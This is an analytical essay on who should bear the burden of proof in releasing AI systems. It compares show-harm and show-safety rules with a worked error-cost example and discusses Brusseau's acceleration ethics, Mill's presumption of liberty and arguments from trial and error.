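# Who must justify deploying AI: the burden of proof and the claim that harm must be shown before stopping

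## What a burden of proof decides

The side that bears the burden of proof has to make its case, and it loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In a criminal court, for example, the prosecutor has to prove guilt, and the accused does not have to prove innocence. In the debate about artificial intelligence, some people hold that companies may build and release AI systems unless somebody shows that the systems do harm, while others hold that a company should first show that its system is acceptably safe. Disputes over pausing AI development, or over testing models before release, are often about who bears this burden, even when both sides read the evidence in much the same way.

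Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. Its staff have tested whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the results are mixed. The model gave real help on some tasks, but on others it made mistakes that a novice would probably not catch. The testers disagree about what the results show overall, and another month of testing might not settle the question. Someone still has to decide whether to sell access, and delaying the decision keeps the model off the market in the meantime. Courts are in the same position. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a court cannot end its work with a "maybe", however contradictory the evidence.

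With these muddled results, the model stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, but is released if the burden falls on the people who want to stop it. Whoever wants to move away from the default (here, release or no release) must persuade others to do so, and the default stands if they fail.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that their version is more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while police in the United Kingdom can stop and search someone on reasonable grounds for suspicion. The choice of standard alone can reverse a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in 1995 and then lost the civil suit that the victim's family brought over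 the same killing.

Lawyers also divide the burden of proof in two. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, distinguishes a burden of production, the duty to raise an issue, from a burden of persuasion, the duty to satisfy the standard once the issue is open. The two can fall on different parties. In Prakken and Sartor's example of a murder trial, from *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, the defence must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. A rule for AI could work the same way. Critics would have to produce a credible sign of danger, such as one worrying test result, and the developer would then have to persuade a regulator that the danger is acceptably small. It is hard to say whether such a rule favours the developer or the critics without knowing how much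 evidence counts as a credible sign.

Prakken and Sartor separate both of these from a tactical burden, which falls on whichever side would lose if the hearing stopped now. The tactical burden can shift repeatedly, while the burden of persuasion stays with one side. This explains some confusion about AI. When a company publishes reassuring test results, usually only the tactical burden shifts to the critics, though people may say that the burden of proof has shifted. If doubt remains at the end, the same side loses as before.

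### Two rules, and what each leaves open

Under a show-harm rule, developers may build and release AI unless someone shows sufficient harm or risk. Under a show-safety rule, they must show that the risk is acceptable before they develop or release it. Ordinary law contains both patterns. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that people may not drive until they have permission, but they may go about their lives unless someone makes the case for committing them to a hospital.

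Stated this briefly, neither rule decides anything about the undecided model. Each needs four details.

The burden of proof can depend on the act in question. Training creates the model, and internal use puts it to work inside the company. Deployment makes it available to people outside. Releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Someone could consistently want proof of harm before training is stopped but proof of safety before weights are released.

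A show-harm rule also has to define harm, which might mean only deaths or might include fraud and lost jobs. More important, the definition might cover risk or only injuries that have already happened. A rule that lets a well-supported forecast stop a release is far stricter than one that requires actual injuries, and people who argue for a show-harm rule do not always say which version they mean. A show-safety rule has to specify how much risk is acceptable and whether benefits can offset it, since no useful technology is free of all risk.

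The third element is the standard of proof, which can range from reasonable suspicion to near certainty. The fourth is the judge, who could be the company's own safety staff, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. The choice of judge can matter more than the other three elements. A rule that requires a company to show its system is safe, but lets the company judge its own case, may restrain it less than a rule that requires proof of harm but is applied by a suspicious regulator. Any AI law has to settle all four.

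### Two mistakes and a threshold

Whoever decides whether to allow a technology can mistakenly permit one that turns out to do serious harm, or mistakenly restrict one that would have been safe and useful. Kaplow describes the strictness of the burden of proof as determining how errors are divided between these two kinds. Ross compares it to a fisherman's choice of net, where a finer mesh lets fewer valuable fish escape but catches more unwanted ones. With the same evidence, a rule that leads to fewer mistaken permissions will lead to more mistaken restrictions, and only better evidence can reduce both.

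Which net to use depends on how bad each mistake is. Say that blocking a safe system costs 1, in whatever units one likes, and that releasing a harmful one costs 9. A correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the system is harmful. Blocking then has an average cost of (1 − p) × 1, because it is a mistake only if the system is safe. Releasing has an average cost of p × 9. Release is the better choice when

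(1 − p) × 1 > p × 9,

which holds when p is below 0.1.

A government might adopt a show-harm rule or a show-safety rule. Under the show-harm rule, the authorities stop a release only if p, the probability of harm, is above 0.5. Under the show-safety rule, they permit a release only if p is below 0.01.

| Probability of harm (p) | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of blocking | Cheaper choice | Show-harm rule | Show-safety rule |
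|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.995 | release | release | release |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | release | release | block |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | block | release | block |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.3 | block | block | block |

At p = 0.3 the show-harm rule gives the wrong answer. The system will probably turn out to be safe, but the expected loss from releasing it is nearly four times the expected loss from blocking it. At p = 0.05 the show-safety rule gives the wrong answer, and the public loses a system that was worth the risk. At the top and bottom of the table the two rules agree. Solum makes the same point about trials, where the burden of proof "drops out" if there is no uncertainty. The rules disagree only when p is between 0.01 and 0.5 in this table, but that range is wide, and a new kind of AI system may well fall inside it.

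Each rule in the example also implies a judgement about how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, whether or not its supporters have made that judgement. If a harmful release is C times as bad as a mistaken restriction, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + C). A standard of 0.5 is therefore right for someone who thinks the two mistakes equally bad, and a standard of 0.01 for someone who thinks a harmful release 99 times worse. Legal theory uses the same arithmetic with the sides reversed, because there the worse mistake is to act against someone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of proof standards, a court should convict only when the odds of guilt exceed the number of times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9, and a ratio of 1 gives 0.5. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone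 thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which, as Ross notes, corresponds to a confidence of roughly 90 per cent.

High stakes alone therefore do not support either rule. Kaplow observes that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change which side is greater. If AI could both cure diseases and cause disasters, so that the losses are 1,000 and 9,000 instead of 1 and 9, the threshold is still 0.1. Anyone who argues from the size of the danger has to show that it has grown relative to the benefits a restriction would forgo. The reverse holds for anyone who argues from the size of the benefits.

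A threshold also does not fix how many mistakes of each kind will occur, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns against hasty readings of Blackstone on this point. Imagine a hundred models, each with a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. The best threshold is 0.1, so the authorities release all of them. On average five do harm, for a total loss of 45, and no model is wrongly blocked. Blocking all hundred would have meant an average loss of 95. In this example, someone who looked back at five disasters and no wrongly blocked models might well conclude, wrongly, that the rule had been reckless.

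This simple sum leaves out what people learn from a limited release, and losses that nobody can reverse. A more basic problem is that it assumes someone knows p. When p is known, the standard decides the outcome and it hardly matters who has the burden. A show-harm rule that blocks above 0.1 and a show-safety rule that permits below 0.1 give the same answer unless p is exactly 0.1. Kaplow weighs harmful and harmless acts in this way, and remarks that the default is immaterial in that analysis.

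This changes when nobody can put a number on the danger. Solum calls uncertainty with usable probabilities "risk" and uncertainty without them "ignorance", and argues that under ignorance no general strategy is clearly the rational one. A cautious person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means holding the model back. A bold person picks the option with the best possible outcome, which means releasing the model if a good system counts as a gain. A third approach treats every possibility as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who lists two, safe and harmful, gets a p of 0.5 and holds the model back. Someone who lists ten harmless ways the release could go and one harmful way gets a p of about 0.09 and releases it.

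When nobody knows whether a system is harmful, the burden of proof alone decides the outcome, so the side it favours has a reason to keep the question unresolved. If opponents must show harm, a developer can make that harder by running few tests and keeping poor records. If the developer must show safety, opponents gain from doubt and can always ask for another study. Courts have faced a version of the first problem. In one of Solum's examples, a company has routinely shredded its files, and nobody can say what they would have proved. He suggests that a court could presume that unreasonably destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it, which would move the burden of persuasion to that party.

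### Burdens in argument and burdens in policy

So far, "burden of proof" has meant a rule about what to do. People also use the phrase for a separate question, which is who ought to give reasons in a discussion. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that when the aim is to find the truth, both sides normally owe reasons for their claims, and neither view should win by default. Dare and Kingsbury say an uneven burden makes sense mainly where people care more about avoiding one kind of error than about finding the truth, as in criminal trials and decisions about safety.

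Dare and Kingsbury's example of a case involving safety is a householder who offers his ladder to a handyman. The handyman may fairly ask for an assurance that the ladder is sound. The householder owes him one, regardless of who spoke first, because a fall is so much worse than an uncleaned gutter. The presumption of innocence works similarly. On their account, a court that presumes innocence acts as if the accused were innocent without taking any view on whether they are.

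The history of stomach ulcers shows both kinds of burden. Doctors long believed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that a bacterium was responsible, and specialists dismissed it. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept until 1994 that antibiotics should be the default treatment. Dare and Kingsbury think the specialists put too heavy a burden on the new theory, but they also report a defence of the doctors, which is that the existing drugs worked well and were safe, while the antibiotics had real side effects. That was a decent reason to keep prescribing the old drugs for a while, but not to ignore the evidence about the bacterium.

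Arguments about AI often confuse the two. "Nobody has shown that this model is dangerous" may accurately describe the discussion so far, but it does not follow that the company should release the model. Nor is "nobody has shown that it is safe" a reason to believe that it is dangerous. The rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it doesn't help much, since "this model is safe" and "this model is dangerous" are both claims. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, examines rules that would assign the burden by the form of a claim, by degree of belief or by consequences, and concludes that none of them helps to settle philosophical disputes.

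People who say that the burden of proof lies with the other side are often giving a starting estimate, for instance that most new technologies have turned out well, or that a system whose makers do not understand it is probably risky. It would be better to state the estimate and the grounds for it, so that the other side can dispute them. People who agree on the estimate may still disagree on the policy, because they may differ on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose two people both put the chance of harm at 0.3, and so agree that the model is probably safe. If they weigh the two mistakes as in the example above, they should also agree to hold it back. But if one of them thinks a harmful release is only twice as bad as a mistaken restriction, that person should favour releasing it.

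## Acceleration ethics: innovation as its own justification

One defence of the show-harm rule is that innovation is valuable in itself, before anyone has estimated its harms or benefits. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University and the University of Trento, calls his version acceleration ethics. *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety* (Brusseau, 2022) contrasts it with conventional AI ethics, under which being able to build something is no reason to build it. On the conventional view, developers first estimate how people might use and abuse an invention, then decide whether it is worth having.

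Brusseau argues that innovation is valuable in itself, as art is, before anyone knows what people will do with the result. Being able to build an inventive model is therefore already an ethical reason to build it. Because that reason exists from the start, the default is to develop and deploy, and "the burden shifts to those who want to stop it". In *How Ethics Diverges between American and European AI*, Brusseau (2025) goes further and says that innovation is "always justified", which leaves only the question of whether someone has a more powerful argument against continuing. On this view, engineers, like artists, do not have to explain why they are creating something.

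A slogan for this position is "initiating is justifying", meaning that starting something already justifies it. Out of context, the slogan could be read the opposite way, as a show-safety rule under which whoever initiates something owes everyone else a justification.

Most people who want faster AI development argue from its results. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett expects quicker medical progress and much greater prosperity for billions of people alive today. Effective accelerationists, whom the *Science* article *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025) criticises, often argue that stagnation is more dangerous than uncontrolled progress. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, opposes requiring permission in advance, arguing in part that the benefits of innovation are slow to appear while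 people exaggerate the risks. Evidence could, at least in principle, disprove any of these claims. Brusseau instead starts from the claim that innovation has value in itself, which a run of bad outcomes could outweigh but not disprove.

### The other elements of the view

The intrinsic value of innovation is one of the five elements of acceleration ethics. Another is that the unknown is encouraging. When nobody can foresee what a new system will do in the world, Brusseau sees a reason to go ahead, whereas conventional ethics treats the uncertainty as a reason to hesitate. He means going ahead because the effects are unknown, not merely in spite of that. He compares this to buying a one-way ticket to an unfamiliar place. In the interview *When Freedom and Authenticity Diverge* he mentions the writer Jack Kerouac, who by Brusseau's account travelled because he did not know what he would find.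 Brusseau does not claim that the unknown will probably turn out well, and in his 2025 article uncertainty is attractive even without the prospect of any particular good outcome.

The view also holds that innovation solves the problems it causes. AI that analyses medical images needs a great deal of personal information, which puts patients' privacy at risk. Engineers can respond by adding random noise to the data or by using machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular records from a trained model. Brusseau would have them develop these remedies while the medical work continues.

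The two remaining elements are about who makes the rules. The first is decentralised governance, in which rules come from users after release instead of from experts beforehand. Brusseau's example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users propose corrections to posts and a note appears if people with diverse views find it helpful. The second is embedded ethics, in which ethicists work alongside engineers and users. Thompson, in *Ethics in the Innovation Process*, counts dozens of proposals for bringing ethics into the early planning of new technology, and a cautious company could adopt one without accepting any view about who bears the burden of proof.

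### Two image generators in 2022

Brusseau developed the theory by contrasting two 2022 systems that generated pictures from text. OpenAI released DALL-E gradually, starting with 400 users so that its staff could review the pictures and study misuse. It also required people to sign in, confirm personal information and pass a screening. Stability AI let anyone use Stable Diffusion without giving a name or an email address. Anna Eshoo, a California congresswoman, objected that Stable Diffusion could produce propaganda, violent images and pornography that DALL-E blocked. She urged the US government to use its existing powers to control the release of unsafe models.

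Brusseau pasted text from Eshoo's letter into DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. DALL-E showed a picture of a puppy and a kitten, with a notice that the request might violate its content policy. Stable Diffusion produced a ghostly, meaningless image. Brusseau objects that DALL-E rejected the text because of what a picture might do, when no picture had done any demonstrable harm. He has a point about this request, since an illustration of a politician's letter would hardly have hurt anyone. But this was one mistaken restriction that did little harm, and to judge the filter, one would also need to know how many harmful pictures it prevented.

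Brusseau does not deny that people could use Stable Diffusion to do harm, for instance by making deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Stability AI kept the system open and offered $200,000 for the best open-source deepfake detector. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a tool that changes a photograph's pixels to disrupt image generators. Brusseau accepts that prizes may not produce effective protection and that academic experiments may not work in practice. He calls these "empirical questions, not ethical ones".

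The two kinds of question are hard to separate here. Part of the case for not slowing down is that further innovation will deal with the damage, so the case is weaker if the remedies fail or arrive late. These remedies would also miss some harms. A detector helps when people might believe a fake, but it does much less for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. The pixel tool protects only the photographs that someone has treated with it, and most people's pictures were online long before it existed.

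People have since used open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and sexual images of children. The victims, who often never used the generator and had no say in its release, bear the harm while others look for a remedy. These abuses do not prove that the open release was a mistake, because people misuse closed systems as well, and a full account would have to include the benefits, such as the early uses in robot navigation and protein design that Brusseau lists.

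A company can also pay for a defence against a system before releasing it. Stability AI could have offered the prize first and waited for a good detector. *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends something close to this. Buterin wants technology to accelerate, with priority for technologies that help people defend themselves. Someone can therefore agree with Brusseau that innovation solves many of the problems it causes and still want a dangerous invention held back until the defence against it is ready.

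Brusseau also compares the accelerationist response to surfing a big wave. It might have been better not to catch the wave, but a surfer already under it can only keep going. The comparison works if stopping is more dangerous than continuing. OpenAI's limit of 400 users suggests that this is often not true for a developer, since the company could keep access small for as long as it liked.

### What intrinsic value can justify

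If innovation has value in itself, people have a reason to innovate. But other people's safety and privacy matter too, so Brusseau needs a further argument that the burden of proof should fall on those who would be at risk.

The earlier arithmetic shows how large that step is. In that example, blocking a safe system cost 1 and releasing a harmful one cost 9, so release was the better choice when the probability of harm, p, was below 0.1. Now add an amount v for the intrinsic value of the innovation, which the world loses whenever the authorities block a system, whether or not the system is harmful. Release is then the better choice when

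p × 9 < (1 − p) × 1 + v,

which holds when p is below (1 + v)/10.

If v is 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2. To justify a show-harm rule that blocks a release only when p is above 0.5, v would have to be 4. The innovation's value purely as an innovation would have to be four times everything else the public loses when the authorities block a safe and useful system. If the harm from a bad release is 999 instead of 9, even a v of 4 gives a threshold of only 0.005. So intrinsic value can make a difference when the possible harm is modest, but it makes very little difference when the possible harm is enormous, unless the value of the innovation grows with the danger. Brusseau could say that it does, since a more powerful model may also be a greater creative achievement, but he would then need to explain why the value grows as fast as the danger.

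Brusseau might also reject adding up goods and harms. His 2025 article describes the acceleration view as deontological and the European Union's AI Act as consequentialist, meaning that the Act judges innovation by its effects. But consequentialists can also claim that something is good in itself. Many of them think this of happiness or knowledge, and they add it to the total. Deontological theories are better known for limiting what people may do to one another in pursuit of something good. A deontologist might well object to exposing strangers to a serious risk for the sake of someone else's creative work.

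The comparison with art has a similar gap. Brusseau points out that people do not think less of a painting because criminals used it to launder money. He reasons the same way about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip machine, which wipes out humanity while doing exactly what its designers built it to do. On the acceleration view, the machine keeps its value as an innovation even though its effects are terrible. One can accept this and still think nobody should build the machine. The comparison shows that people can judge a work separately from its consequences, but not that they should ignore those consequences when deciding whether to allow it.

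Artists usually don't have to justify their work, because a bad painting hurts nobody. But a sculptor who wants to hang ten tonnes of steel over a pavement can expect the city to ask for an engineer's calculations first, however good the sculpture is, because bystanders are at risk. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, argues that many new technologies are partly experiments on the people they affect, and that society should control them as strictly as it controls medical experiments. The chapter treats being experimental as a matter of degree, since even a new bridge is to some extent an experiment. By that measure, a system that millions of people rely on needs more justification than an image generator that only its designer uses.

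Brusseau also says that art and AI are worthwhile even before anyone reveals the finished work to the public. If so, a developer who trains an inventive model and keeps it in the laboratory has already achieved that value, and the argument supports building the model but gives no reason to deploy it. In the arithmetic above, v would count against a ban on training but would be zero once the model exists, and the threshold for release would fall back to 0.1. Brusseau could reply that users innovate too, and that holding a model back stops them from making things with it. That is fair, but the case for release would then depend on what people do with the model, which is the kind of evidence that conventional ethics requires.

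A critic could instead deny that harmful technology is innovation at all. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a position paper by Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), raises this question in its full title and defines responsible innovation as ambition kept in check by democratic values and fundamental rights. This definition does not help much with the burden of proof, because someone would still have to find out whether a new system violates rights, and people would still disagree about who has to show it and when.

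### Whether uncertainty favours anyone

Like Brusseau, people who study the ethics of new technology often start from the fact that the future is unknown. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes this as a basic difficulty for the whole field, which usually responds by trying to anticipate problems. Solum's argument about ignorance applies here too, and neither Brusseau's response nor the field's is clearly the rational one.

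Brusseau would say that this misses his point, because he values the unknown for itself and is not betting on the outcome. Some people do live by that attitude. But a traveller with a one-way ticket mostly risks his own comfort and safety, and his taste for the unknown is a good reason for him to go but not for his neighbours to join him. A developer who releases a powerful system exposes other people to the unknown, including many who would prefer to know what will happen.

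Valuing the unknown can also be a reason for restraint. A disaster that killed most people would prevent a great deal of exploration, and so would a government that used AI to hold power permanently. Someone who cares about open possibilities should want to avoid both, even if that means a delay.

A better argument for going ahead under uncertainty is that people learn from using a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both this kind of learning and learning by waiting. In hindsight, the paper judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments to have been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. This supports Brusseau's side. The paper still defends speed limits in principle, to deal with the risks that firms impose on everyone else. If people also learn by waiting, the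 fastest pace is not always the best way to learn.

### The Telus chatbot

Brusseau (2025), in *A Case Study in Acceleration AI Ethics*, applies the five elements to a customer-support agent from Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company. Innovation can directly solve innovation's problems here, because a second AI agent can pose as a customer and check the first for wrong answers far more often than human testers could. Brusseau concludes that a company can be socially responsible through innovation, without sacrificing either, though he grants that real cases are less clear-cut than the theory. He published a further article on the case in *Law, Ethics & Technology* in 2026.

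Telus launched its chatbot in 2024 and made it available to more than 20 million subscribers. In May 2025, Armilla AI (2025), a company that sells AI insurance and risk assessments, announced that it had finished an independent evaluation that Telus had commissioned. Its staff had tested the chatbot in English and French for safety and bias, among other things, and had tried to provoke failures. Armilla AI reported a high level of performance and safety, but its announcement includes no error rates. The case fits the acceleration view because Telus deployed the chatbot before the outside evaluation was finished.

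Much of what Telus did would also please a cautious regulator. In a report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, Telus describes adversarial testing that includes people without technical training, because they may use a system in ways that engineers do not expect. According to Telus's *Responsible AI* page, its support tool was the first in the world to earn a particular international certificate for privacy by design. A company this careful could probably have met a rule requiring it to show that a chatbot was safe before release, perhaps with some delay. The case is therefore weak evidence about which rule is better. Stronger evidence would come from a developer that could not show its system was safe, released it anyway, and then dealt successfully with the problems.

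The stakes are also low. A support chatbot can misstate a bill, reveal personal details, or make a promise the company does not want to keep. Air Canada's chatbot made such a promise, and the newsletter post *we like big bots and we dont like* recounts the ruling that held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer. A show-harm rule works well in cases like this because the customer notices the problem, and the company can pay for the loss and correct the system. Those conditions do not hold for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, where the first clear evidence of harm could be an outbreak. Brusseau writes that there is no reason to think a single answer covers every application of AI, so he could accept a different rule for such a model.

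### What would be reason enough to stop

Brusseau responds to the charge of recklessness by saying that his view "does not make AI unstoppable", because ethical reasons can halt a project if they outweigh the creative reason for it. The reply is fair, since every show-harm rule allows for stopping. But how much stopping a rule allows depends on its details, and Brusseau leaves most of them open.

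Brusseau's examples suggest that he gives little weight to forecasts of harm. He criticises OpenAI's filter for acting on what a picture might do, and says that the AI Act "recoils from the unknown" because it restricts some systems before there is empirical evidence of damage. He asks only for "persuasive reasons" as the standard of proof. When his interviewer in *When Freedom and Authenticity Diverge* asked where the speed limit should be and who should set it, he answered neither question, and said that everyone will have their own answers about the value of innovation and of the unknown.

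Decentralised governance makes users the judges of harm. They can notice when a chatbot gives bad answers, but they are badly placed to speak for people outside the system, such as the woman in the fake picture, and some of them want the very use that harms her. The idea that innovation solves innovation's problems is also in tension with the claim that a project should stop once harm is shown. If the proper response to any harm is more innovation, showing harm is never enough to stop a project. Critics would also have to show that no remedy will arrive in time, which would mean making predictions about technology that nobody has invented yet.

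Brusseau could fill these gaps and still value innovation by accepting, for instance, that a credible forecast of grave and irreversible harm to bystanders is reason enough to stop unless a working remedy already exists. Developers of image generators and chatbots would keep most of the freedom he wants for them. The developer of a model that might help with a biological weapon would have to answer a credible warning before going ahead, which is much the same burden as under a show-safety rule.

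## Liberty and trial and error: why restriction may need the stronger case

Someone who doubts that innovation is valuable in itself may still prefer a show-harm rule. They may think that people should be free to act unless there is a good reason to stop them, or that nobody can learn whether a technology is safe without using it. Both arguments are older than the debate about AI, and the people who developed them recognised some limits to them.

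### The presumption of liberty

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), his case for the legal equality of the sexes, that in practical matters "the burthen of proof is supposed to be with those who are against liberty". He included anyone who wants to limit what people in general may do or to deny one group what others have. Mill complained that his opponents reversed the burden when the subject was women.

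Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, applied the presumption to legislation in *Harm to Others* (1984). He argued that legislators should leave citizens free rather than impose a legal duty on them, other things being equal, and that coercion always needs a special justification. Unlike Brusseau's argument, Feinberg's does not depend on the quality of what people make, so someone who builds a dull chatbot has as much claim to be left alone as someone who builds an original one.

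The presumption determines who has to give a reason, but not which reasons are good enough. Mill's answer in *On Liberty* (1859) is the harm principle, under which society may use force against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. He counts risk as well as injury, writing that a "definite risk of damage" to other people takes an act out of the province of liberty. But he thinks society should put up with harm that is merely "contingent", where the act breaks no duty and hurts no identifiable person. A general unease about what AI is doing to society would probably not meet this test, but experiments in which a model helped novices grow a dangerous virus probably would.

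Mill also discusses the sale of poison. If people bought it only to commit murder, he says, the government would be right to ban it. Since it also has useful purposes, he proposes that the seller label it and record who bought it, how much and for what purpose. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. So Mill accepts some precautions before anyone has done harm, but looks for ones that place little burden on honest buyers. An AI company that checks the identity of customers who want help with advanced biology is taking a similar precaution.

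Feinberg argues that a graver harm needs to be less probable to justify a prohibition, and that it is reasonable to accept more risk when the dangerous conduct is more useful. The earlier threshold calculation uses these same quantities. Liberty can be added to it as another loss from blocking a system, alongside the lost value of innovation. Like that value, it makes little difference when the possible harm is enormous.

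### Companies, customers and bystanders

Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with individuals, while the most powerful AI systems come from companies. Mill says in *On Liberty* that trade is a social act, because whoever sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. He supports free trade because competition gives people cheaper and better goods, which is separate from his argument for individual liberty. An AI company therefore can't claim the full presumption of liberty that Mill gives individuals. A ban on a company arguably restricts the people acting together through it, but the law protects its shareholders from having to pay for most of the damage it does, which weakens their claim to be left alone until the damage has happened.

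The company's customers have a better claim. Mill objects to bans on alcohol and to some restrictions on poison because they interfere with the buyer, not because they interfere with the seller. Someone who wants to use an AI system to understand a diagnosis or write a novel loses some freedom if the government keeps the system off the market. So does a programmer who wants to study a model's weights at home.

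Mill would leave adults free to do dangerous things together if everyone involved agrees freely and nobody deceives them. A person who uses a chatbot knowing that it makes mistakes has roughly agreed to put up with them. The people who would catch a virus engineered with AI's help have not agreed to that risk, and illness or death would also restrict their freedom. Once there is credible evidence of a serious risk to them, their liberty is at stake as well as that of AI's developers and users, so a presumption in favour of liberty cannot settle which side should bear the remaining doubt.

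The presumption is therefore a good reason to give critics what lawyers call the burden of production, so that a government cannot restrict a system without some definite evidence of danger. It is a weaker reason to make them carry the burden of persuasion throughout the dispute.

### Discovering safety through use

Proponents of trial and error try to fill this gap by arguing that a show-harm rule makes everyone safer, including bystanders. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked a rule he called trial without error, under which nobody may try something new without first guaranteeing that it will be harmless. Nobody can guarantee that about something they have never tried, so the rule prevents the trials that would help show whether it is safe.

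Wildavsky also argued that the same activity often both creates and reduces danger. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting at home, but regular running can lower the overall risk. Banning everything that might trigger a heart attack could therefore cause more heart attacks.

Trial and error is supposed to let a company release a new product to a few people, repair the faults some of them run into, and then release it more widely, while competitors avoid making the same mistakes. Useful products also make society richer, so that people can afford better hospitals and sturdier houses. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. Money spent on preventing the wrong danger is mostly wasted, while wealth and general knowledge help with many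 dangers that nobody predicted. He still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

The part of the argument about wealth depends on how much a restriction costs. A ban on an entire industry could make a country noticeably poorer, and its people less healthy as a result. Delaying one chatbot for three months while its developer finishes testing would barely reduce national income, especially if customers can keep using the previous version. The loss could be much larger if the delayed system would have found new medicines.

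Keeping things as they are can be dangerous too. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power. People still wanted more electricity, so delays to nuclear plants led to more burning of coal. If AI development stopped now, people would still use existing systems to spread disinformation and replace workers. The post concludes only that there are risks on both sides. This is an objection to assuming that "no release" is the safe default, but it does not show that release is safer.

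### Permission by default

The transhumanist philosopher Max More turned similar ideas into a decision procedure. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. More wrote it in reply to precautionary principles, which allow or require restraint before harm is scientifically certain. He argues that such principles focus on the harm a new technology might do and ignore both its benefits and the natural dangers people already face. He wants "learning by acting" as well as anticipation, and would usually respond to bad side effects with compensation and repair instead of prohibition.

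Under More's principle, decision-makers should still consult everyone affected, compare all reasonable alternatives and revisit the decision when conditions may have changed. They may impose restrictions in proportion to the likely damage, but only if the damage has "both significant probability and severity". The probability requirement is a problem when a disaster is severe but unlikely. Suppose blocking a safe system loses 1 unit of value, releasing a harmful one loses 999, and the probability that the system is harmful is 0.01. The average loss is then 9.99 from releasing and 0.99 from blocking. Yet one per cent may not count as a significant probability, and if it doesn't, More's test rules out even considering a restriction. Elsewhere in the principle, he gives priority to irreversible effects and prefers measures with the highest expected value, which favours blocking. He does not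 say which instruction to follow when they conflict.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applies the idea mainly to digital technology. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argues that experimentation with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". In his view, an invention should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people can deal with any problems later. He worries that if governments base policy on worst cases, they will prevent the best cases from happening. He accepts that some precaution may be necessary when the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a danger must meet all four conditions, this exception might not cover a model that helped someone develop a weapon over three years, because the resulting catastrophe could be irreversible but would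 hardly be immediate.

The legal system can also learn by trial and error. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that because people are so bad at forecasting technology, law should come from judges deciding one dispute at a time rather than from legislators trying to prevent problems in advance. A court that rules on a real accident has evidence that no legislature had beforehand, but it has to wait for the accident and for a victim who is able to sue.

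### When errors are useful

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, set out the main difficulty in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an article against nuclear power. He argued that trial and error is appropriate only if there is good reason to expect the errors to be small, and if people can recognise and correct them promptly. We can add that people must be able to tell what caused the harm, or they will not know what to repair.

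The rarer a fault is, the larger a first release must be to reveal it. If a fault appears once in every thousand uses, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will appear at least once in 400 uses, and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. For a fault that appears once in a million uses, reaching 95 per cent takes about three million uses. Small releases therefore reveal common faults well, but rare ones tend to appear only after a system has spread. This is tolerable if the rare fault is a rude answer, but not if a single occurrence could start an epidemic.

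The longer a fault goes unrepaired, the more harm it does. If a system is used a million times a day and one use in a thousand is harmful, a company that finds and repairs the fault within a day allows about a thousand harmful uses, while one that takes a year allows 365,000. Some harms also take a long time to appear. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, so builders could keep installing it for years before those cancers appeared.

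It may also be hard to identify the cause. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice will rarely know which company's software made the voice. Even when the cause is clear, repair depends on how the developer released the system. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not weights it has published. So the argument from trial and error supports releasing a model as an online service more strongly than it supports publishing the weights.

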